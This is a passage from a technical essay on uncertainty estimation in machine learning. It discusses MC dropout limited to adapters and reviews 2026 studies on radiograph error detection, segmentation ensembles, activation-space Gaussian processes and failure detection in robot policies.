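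Both experiments vary the share of weights subject to dropout only within the adapters. A direct test would keep one trained model fixed and extend the dropout masks from the adapters into the frozen layers. In a model the size of Llama-2 7B, rank-8 adapters on the query and value matrices hold about 1 million weights if placed in 8 layers and 4.2 million if placed in all 32, or 0.015% and 0.06% of the model's 7 billion. The next steps could add dropout to a tenth, half and finally all of the frozen layers. The model should have been pretrained with dropout, since otherwise the masks might only show how sensitive it is to losing units.

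The test would have to keep the total disturbance constant, because more masks cause more variation even if they add no information. Researchers could adjust the dropout rate for each subset until the raw scores on familiar questions have the same average variance. If masks throughout the network at a rate of 0.1 gave 100 times the variance of masks in the adapters, the network-wide rate would have to fall to about 0.0011 to match. Researchers would also need several subsets of each size, some near the input and some near the output, to separate the effects of size and position.

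A study should mainly measure how well mutual information separates wrong answers from right ones among questions with similar single-run confidence. With 1,000 questions, 300 of them answered wrong, an AUROC of 0.70 has a standard error of about 0.02, so comparing subsets reliably would take several thousand questions. Some of these questions should cover a subject that the researchers deliberately left out of pretraining, which in practice means using a small model.

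If the ranking is as good with masks only in the adapters as with masks everywhere, including on the omitted subject, the small subset is enough for that model. If the ranking improves only when the masks reach the frozen layers, adapter-only dropout was missing uncertainty that masking those layers can detect. A poor ranking at every size would be harder to interpret, because dropout may be a bad way to sample plausible weights wherever it is applied. Comparing several pretrained bases, as proposed earlier, would help. If the bases disagree about the omitted subject and the masked passes don't, the problem is dropout itself rather than the size of the subset.

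## What vision models and robot policies show

The most favourable recent result for MC dropout comes from chest radiographs. In *Bayesian uncertainty estimation improves clinical decision making in medical AI agents*, Hauke, Wienholt and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned DINOv2, a pretrained image model with about 21 million parameters, to recognise eight findings such as an enlarged heart or fluid around a lung. They used up to 137,593 training images. At inference they switched on every dropout layer at a rate of 0.1, added another before the output layer, and ran 30 passes per image. The uncertainty score was the standard deviation of the 30 probabilities. The prediction came from a single pass with dropout off, so dropout at inference could not lower its accuracy.

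### Error detection in chest radiographs

Hauke and colleagues tested whether the dropout score helps to find errors once the confidence from a single run is known, which neither the student-answer study nor the adapter experiments on language models did. Ranking predictions by how close the single-run probability was to 0.5 detected errors with an AUROC of 0.74. Combining that distance with the dropout score in a logistic regression gave 0.77. The gain before rounding was 0.023 (95% confidence interval 0.014 to 0.033), so the dropout passes added some information about errors.

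Part of the gain may also come from a difference between "yes" and "no" predictions. The distance from 0.5 is the same for probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, but for a rare finding, a confident "yes" may be wrong more often than an equally confident "no". If the passes also vary more when the model predicts "yes", the dropout score helps the regression distinguish the two cases. Giving the regression the probability itself would remove this advantage.

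The researchers also trained the model on ten subsets of the data, from about 138 images to the full set. More data lowered the average spread between passes at every stage of training, as it had in Kendall and Gal's experiments. But the spread rose again late in training, along with the loss on held-out images, as the model overfitted. Hauke and colleagues conclude that MC dropout detects the loss of generalisation. That makes the score a useful warning sign, but the late rise is hard to reconcile with the Bayesian interpretation, because a posterior depends only on the prior and the data, and neither changes between epoch 30 and epoch 150.

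In the last experiment, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 received the classifier's results for 500 cases. For each finding, it either accepted the classifier's answer or escalated the case, for example by asking a radiologist for a second reading. The agent received either the prediction alone or the prediction and the dropout score. This information was given either as raw numbers or as a flag that marked the finding as "elevated risk" or "normal".

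With the dropout score included, the agent caught 63% of the classifier's errors when it received raw numbers and 79% when it received the flag. Among findings with above-median dropout uncertainty, the share in which it accepted a wrong answer fell from 8.5% with raw numbers to 2.7% with the flag. The agent had the uncertainty information in both cases, so the drop reflects the format and not the value of dropout. A flag based on the prediction alone also raised the share of errors caught, by 11 percentage points over raw numbers.

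The flag also made the agent more cautious: the agent escalated 84% of the more uncertain findings, compared with 66% when it was given raw numbers. If all these percentages are shares of the same findings, the agent accepted 34% of the answers with raw numbers, of which about 25% were wrong, and 16% with the flag, of which about 17% were wrong. Accepting only 16% at the old error rate would have cut the 8.5% to 4.0%. More than three quarters of the improvement therefore came from accepting fewer answers, which creates more work for radiologists.

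The dropout masks in this study covered most of the network, so the result supports MC dropout in general but doesn't show that masking only a small part would work as well. The model also had 21 million parameters, far fewer than the language models on which adapter-only dropout had little effect.

### Freezing part of a segmentation model

In *ST-LoRA*, Farag, Hoxha and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of frozen weights in image segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel, using images of cauliflowers and sweet peppers. They estimated uncertainty from an ensemble of adapters instead of dropout passes. During a single training run, the learning rate repeatedly falls and jumps back up, and they save a snapshot of the adapter at the end of each cycle. The snapshots share one frozen base.

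Compared with the same kind of ensemble with all its weights trained, the adapter ensemble had about the same calibration error for two of three model designs and 31% lower error for the third, across five training seeds. So an ensemble that varies mainly in its adapters can be as well calibrated as one that varies in all its weights, although calibration does not test the disagreement between the ensemble's members.

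Two further experiments each froze one half of Mask2Former, a segmentation model. Its encoder turns an image into features, and its decoder turns the features into pixel labels. With the encoder frozen and adapters only in the decoder, performance was close to random at every rank. With the decoder frozen and adapters only in the encoder, a few versions gained a little accuracy, but nearly all had much worse calibration. Farag and colleagues explain that the frozen decoder still applies a mapping fitted to its original training images, which doesn't suit the adapted features.

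Freezing the decoder changes two things at once, so this result is not direct evidence that frozen weights hide uncertainty. It prevents the ensemble members from differing in the decoder and the decoder from learning the new task. A decoder that cannot adapt may give badly scaled probabilities even in a single model. To separate the two effects, one could train a model with adapters and dropout in both the encoder and the decoder, then apply dropout masks at inference to the encoder's adapters, the decoder's adapters or both. The trained weights would be identical in all three cases, so any difference would come from where the masks were applied.

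Farag and colleagues also varied the dropout rate in the adapters and tested the models on images with 19 kinds and strengths of corruption. Accuracy held up best at rates of 0.2 to 0.25 and was worse at 0.1 and 0.3, but a rate of 0.3 gave the best calibration for corruptions such as changes in brightness. The ensemble members are snapshots, so these results show how dropout during training affects what the adapters learn, not whether disagreement between masks would identify pixels the model gets wrong.

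### Variance from stored activations

A different approach leaves the frozen weights alone and checks whether a new input produces internal values like those the training data produced. Bergna, Depeweg and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks*, propose such a method, called GAPA, short for Gaussian process activations. It works as follows:

1. Run the training inputs through the frozen network once, and store the values that enter the activation functions of chosen layers.
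2. Group the stored values into clusters and keep only the cluster centres.
3. For a new input, find the nearest centres, normally 50, and give each unit a variance that grows with distance from them.
4. Carry this variance through the remaining layers to the output, in the same single pass that makes the prediction.

A Gaussian process starts from a prior guess at a function and corrects it wherever the data differ from it. In GAPA, the prior guess is the network's own activation function and the data are values of that same function, so the correction is always zero. Each unit therefore keeps its original output as its mean, and the network's predictions stay the same. The variance depends only on where the stored points lie, not on the size of the correction.

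If a layer computes a weighted sum of independent units with weights wⱼ and variances vⱼ, the variance of the sum is Σ wⱼ²vⱼ. Bergna and colleagues treat the units as independent, an approximation that saves memory. An activation function then multiplies the variance by the square of its slope.

They compared GAPA with MC dropout on a small network with two hidden layers of 200 units, trained on either handwritten digits or pictures of clothing, and used the other set as unfamiliar inputs. The AUROC in the table measures how well the mutual information score separates familiar from unfamiliar images. The single run has no disagreement to measure, so its AUROC is based on entropy instead.

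| Method | NLL on digits | ECE on digits | AUROC, trained on digits | AUROC, trained on clothing | Test time on digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run, dropout off | 0.068 | 0.005 | 0.919 | 0.846 | 1.2 s |
| MC dropout | 0.072 | 0.009 | 0.944 | 0.911 | 4.3 s |
| Deep ensemble | 0.069 | 0.038 | 0.962 | 0.938 | 11.9 s |
| GAPA | 0.073 | 0.016 | 0.976 | 0.993 | 2.1 s |

GAPA recognised unfamiliar images better than MC dropout did in both directions and took about half the time. Its calibration on familiar digits was slightly worse than dropout's, so ranking the methods by ECE would not have shown its main advantage, recognising unfamiliar images. But telling digits from clothing is an easy test, and Bergna and colleagues did not include MC dropout in their comparison on larger image classifiers.

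GAPA also had a lower NLL than MC dropout on three large regression datasets, for example 3.11 against 3.85 on taxi data. But for regression, GAPA adds a trained output that estimates the noise for each input, and some of the gain may come from that output rather than from the stored activations.

Bergna and colleagues also applied the method to a language model, LLaMA-3.2-3B. They stored about 12 million sets of internal values that the model produced on Wikipedia text, then used the epistemic score to tell Wikipedia passages from other web text. With more than about 1,000 cluster centres, the score separated the two better than the entropy of the model's ordinary output did at any temperature, even one chosen to give the best result on the test data.

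They acknowledge that the web text was probably unfamiliar only relative to the stored examples, since LLaMA had been pretrained on similar text. The same problem affects anyone who fine-tunes a model around a frozen base without access to the pretraining data. If they store only their fine-tuning examples, the score will be high for every subject outside the new task, whether or not pretraining covered it.

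### Noise inside a robot policy

A robot policy is a model that chooses a robot's actions. Vision-language-action models are policies that work from camera images and a written instruction, and they usually start from a pretrained model of images and text. Lee and Har (2026) consider MC dropout unsuitable for these models because many were trained without dropout. In *Perturbation-Based Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, they instead add Gaussian noise to hidden activations in the part of the model that processes the input.

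Each attempt at a task uses five noise patterns. Each pattern stays fixed throughout the attempt, so it acts like one slightly altered model. The uncertainty score is the variance of the planned actions across the five patterns, averaged over a few recent steps. The attempt's overall score is the highest value it reaches.

Lee and Har tested the method with the policy π0.5 on LIBERO-PRO, a set of simulated household tasks with changed object positions or surroundings. The score separated failed from successful attempts with an average AUROC of 0.86 across eight groups of tasks. Sampling five actions from the unaltered policy gave an average of 0.79 and did worse than adding noise in all eight groups. With only the first 70% of the maximum attempt length, the averages were 0.79 with noise and 0.73 with sampling.

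These figures may overstate how well either method predicts failure. A successful attempt ends when the robot completes the task, but a failed one can continue to the time limit. The extra steps give the score more chances to reach a high maximum, even if it contains no information about the failure. This affects both methods, so the advantage of noise over sampling is more reliable than the AUROC values.

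The algebra shows what the noise measures. If a layer multiplies its input h by W and adds a constant b, then adding noise ε to h gives

W(h + ε) + b = Wh + (b + Wε).

The noise is equivalent to a random change in b, and its size at that layer is the same for every input. One input scores higher than another only because the later frozen layers amplify the noise more. The score therefore measures sensitivity, which may not match uncertainty about the weights. The amount of noise also has to suit the model. Lee and Har compared scores with known successes and failures and found that the best standard deviation was 0.25 for π0.5 and 0.1 for another policy.

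A revised version of the method replaces the activation noise with random low-rank changes to the weights, without training an adapter. Its AUROC averaged 0.866 over 12 groups of tasks, compared with 0.814 for sampling actions. Two other measures, which score how unusual the model's internal representation of the input is, averaged only 0.625 and 0.736, partly because the robot could succeed in unfamiliar surroundings.

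The ranking changed on a real robot arm. Lee and Har trained the policy on 50 demonstrations with a green cup and tested it with a black one. The better of the two novelty measures reached an AUROC of 0.948, against 0.862 for the random weight changes. But the test had only 20 failures and 30 successes, so an AUROC of 0.86 has a standard error of about 0.06, and the difference could be due to chance.

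### Distance from the demonstrations

Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, measure distance from the training data without adding any noise. They store the embeddings that a trained policy, SmolVLA, produces for its training demonstrations. For a new observation, the score starts at 1 and falls by the amount that the stored observations "explain". A stored observation explains more the closer it is to the new one, and several that resemble each other count for less than the same number of distinct ones. With a single stored observation at distance d, the score is

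1 − exp(−d²/ℓ²) / (1 + λ).

Here ℓ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance, and λ is a small constant such as 0.001. The score is about 0.001 at the stored observation, 0.63 at a distance of ℓ, and 0.98 at 2ℓ. The score is the variance of a Gaussian process, and it can be computed without the demonstrated actions or further training.

The earlier model with two weights of 2, trained only on the input (1, 1), shows how distance differs from weight noise. The table uses 10,000 observations, a dropout rate of 0.1 and ℓ = 1. The first two columns are variances on the same scale, whereas the distance score lies between 0 and 1.

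| Test input | Exact posterior variance | Dropout variance | Distance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.0001 | 0.89 | almost 0 |
| (1, −1) | 2 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| (2, 2) | 0.0004 | 3.56 | 0.86 |

Distance correctly separates (1, 1) from (1, −1) because it depends on where the training inputs were. Dropout cannot separate them because its score depends only on the trained weights and the size of the input. But distance also gives a high score to (2, 2), where the model can predict the answer almost exactly by doubling what it learned at (1, 1), because distance doesn't measure which patterns the model can extend to new inputs.

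Keller and colleagues built two versions of the score. The context version uses the embeddings of the images, the instruction and the robot's state, and the decoder version uses the part of the policy that produces actions. On LIBERO-10, a set of ten simulated tasks, they compared both versions with scores based on disagreement between two separately trained policies.

In the table, the correlation is between a task's average uncertainty and its failure rate. The referral gain measures how useful the score is for choosing which situations to hand to a stronger policy, where 0 matches random choice and 1 matches the best possible order. The success rate is for a policy that used the score to make 75 requests for demonstrations, which could return ones it already had. Requesting demonstrations at random gave a success rate of 54.7%.

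| Score | Rank correlation with failure | Referral gain | Success after 75 requests | Time to score 500 situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two policies, velocity disagreement | 0.75 | 0.48 | 61.9% | 38.8 min |
| Two policies, Gaussian approximation | 0.66 | 0.42 | 64.4% | 13.8 min |
| Distance, context version | 0.77 | 0.50 | 65.7% | 0.8 min |
| Distance, decoder version | 0.75 | 0.51 | 61.8% | 8.9 min |
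| Number of demonstrations per task | 0.82 | 0.52 | – | – |

The distance scores did about as well as the ensembles on all three measures. Avoiding repeats may have helped their success rates, since all 75 requests made using them returned new demonstrations, compared with averages of 69 for velocity disagreement and 63 for the Gaussian approximation. The context version was up to about 50 times faster to run and took about one minute to prepare for each round of new demonstrations, compared with 44 minutes for velocity disagreement, which requires retraining the second policy. Keller and colleagues did not test MC dropout. The ensembles had only two policies and the experiments used only three training seeds, so the results don't establish that distance matches ensembles in general.

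### What the robot benchmark rewards

The last row of the table counts how many demonstrations of each task the policy had trained on. This count does not estimate uncertainty, yet it did at least as well as every uncertainty score in the two columns where it has a value. At the start of the experiment, the training data covered only three of the ten tasks. The policy succeeded in 70 to 88% of attempts at those three and almost always failed at the other seven. A score could therefore do very well just by recognising the seven tasks without demonstrations.

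Keller and colleagues measured how much of the variation in outcomes a score could explain within a task. Before any new demonstrations, differences between tasks accounted for 71 to 76% of the variance, while repeatable differences between starting situations within a task accounted for only 3 to 7%. After ten rounds of random demonstrations, about 44% of the variance came from differences between repeated attempts at the same situation, which no score can predict from the starting observation.

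Ranking situations only within each task gave a referral gain at that point of 0.11 for the decoder version, 0.07 for velocity disagreement and 0.05 for the context version. A ranking based on the stronger policy's advantage in one previous attempt reached 0.27. The benchmark therefore shows that a score detects missing tasks, which is useful when a robot meets a new task, but it hardly tests whether the score can find the difficult cases within a familiar one.

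To test whether distance can identify individual cases that need help, the researchers trained new policies on all ten tasks and altered the starting observations, for example by rewording the instruction or blacking out the wrist camera. The stronger policy had trained with the same kinds of change. The within-task referral gain rose to 0.46 for the decoder version and 0.40 for both the context version and velocity disagreement. This is better evidence that distance can identify such cases, at least when a stronger policy has learned to handle them.

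### Harmless surprises and hidden differences

Unfamiliar inputs do not always cause errors. Slight noise in the camera images raised the distance scores without any observed drop in the success rate. Of the changes the decoder version detected almost perfectly, some lowered the success rate by less than 20 percentage points and others caused complete failure. Scene changes that it detected only moderately well lowered the success rate by about 40 points.

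A low distance score doesn't guarantee that the policy will succeed either. Keller and colleagues' formula uses only the stored observations, so the score would be the same if the demonstrated actions were wrong or the policy had failed to learn them. The dropout estimate does depend on the trained weights, so it can change when the policy learns something different from the same observations.

Distance also fails when the network represents different inputs almost identically, which Keller and colleagues call feature collapse. Compressing the embeddings can have the same effect. In one test, the researchers shifted the robot arm's reported position by 3 centimetres. The context version did no better than chance at detecting the change (AUROC 0.50), and the decoder version and velocity disagreement both reached only 0.62. A separate distance score that read only the robot's state detected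 every case. The context version also included the state, but only as 8 of the 2,888 numbers that the researchers then compressed to 512.

Adding separate scores for each input does not solve the problem, because each input can be familiar while the combination is not. When the researchers gave the robot an instruction from another task, whose objects were not in the scene, the scores computed from only the instruction or only the images performed at chance. The context version, which uses the embeddings after the network has combined its inputs, detected the mismatch with an AUROC of 0.93, and the decoder version reached 1.00.

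In a large model with a frozen base, the features that determine these distances come mostly from pretraining. Like adapter-only dropout, the distance score leaves out the variance between plausible bases. If the base gives a rare drug nearly the same embedding as a common one, the rare drug will score as equally familiar. Measuring distances in the embeddings of a second, separately pretrained model could help find such cases. An input near the training data in the first model but far from it in the second may contain a difference that the first does not represent.
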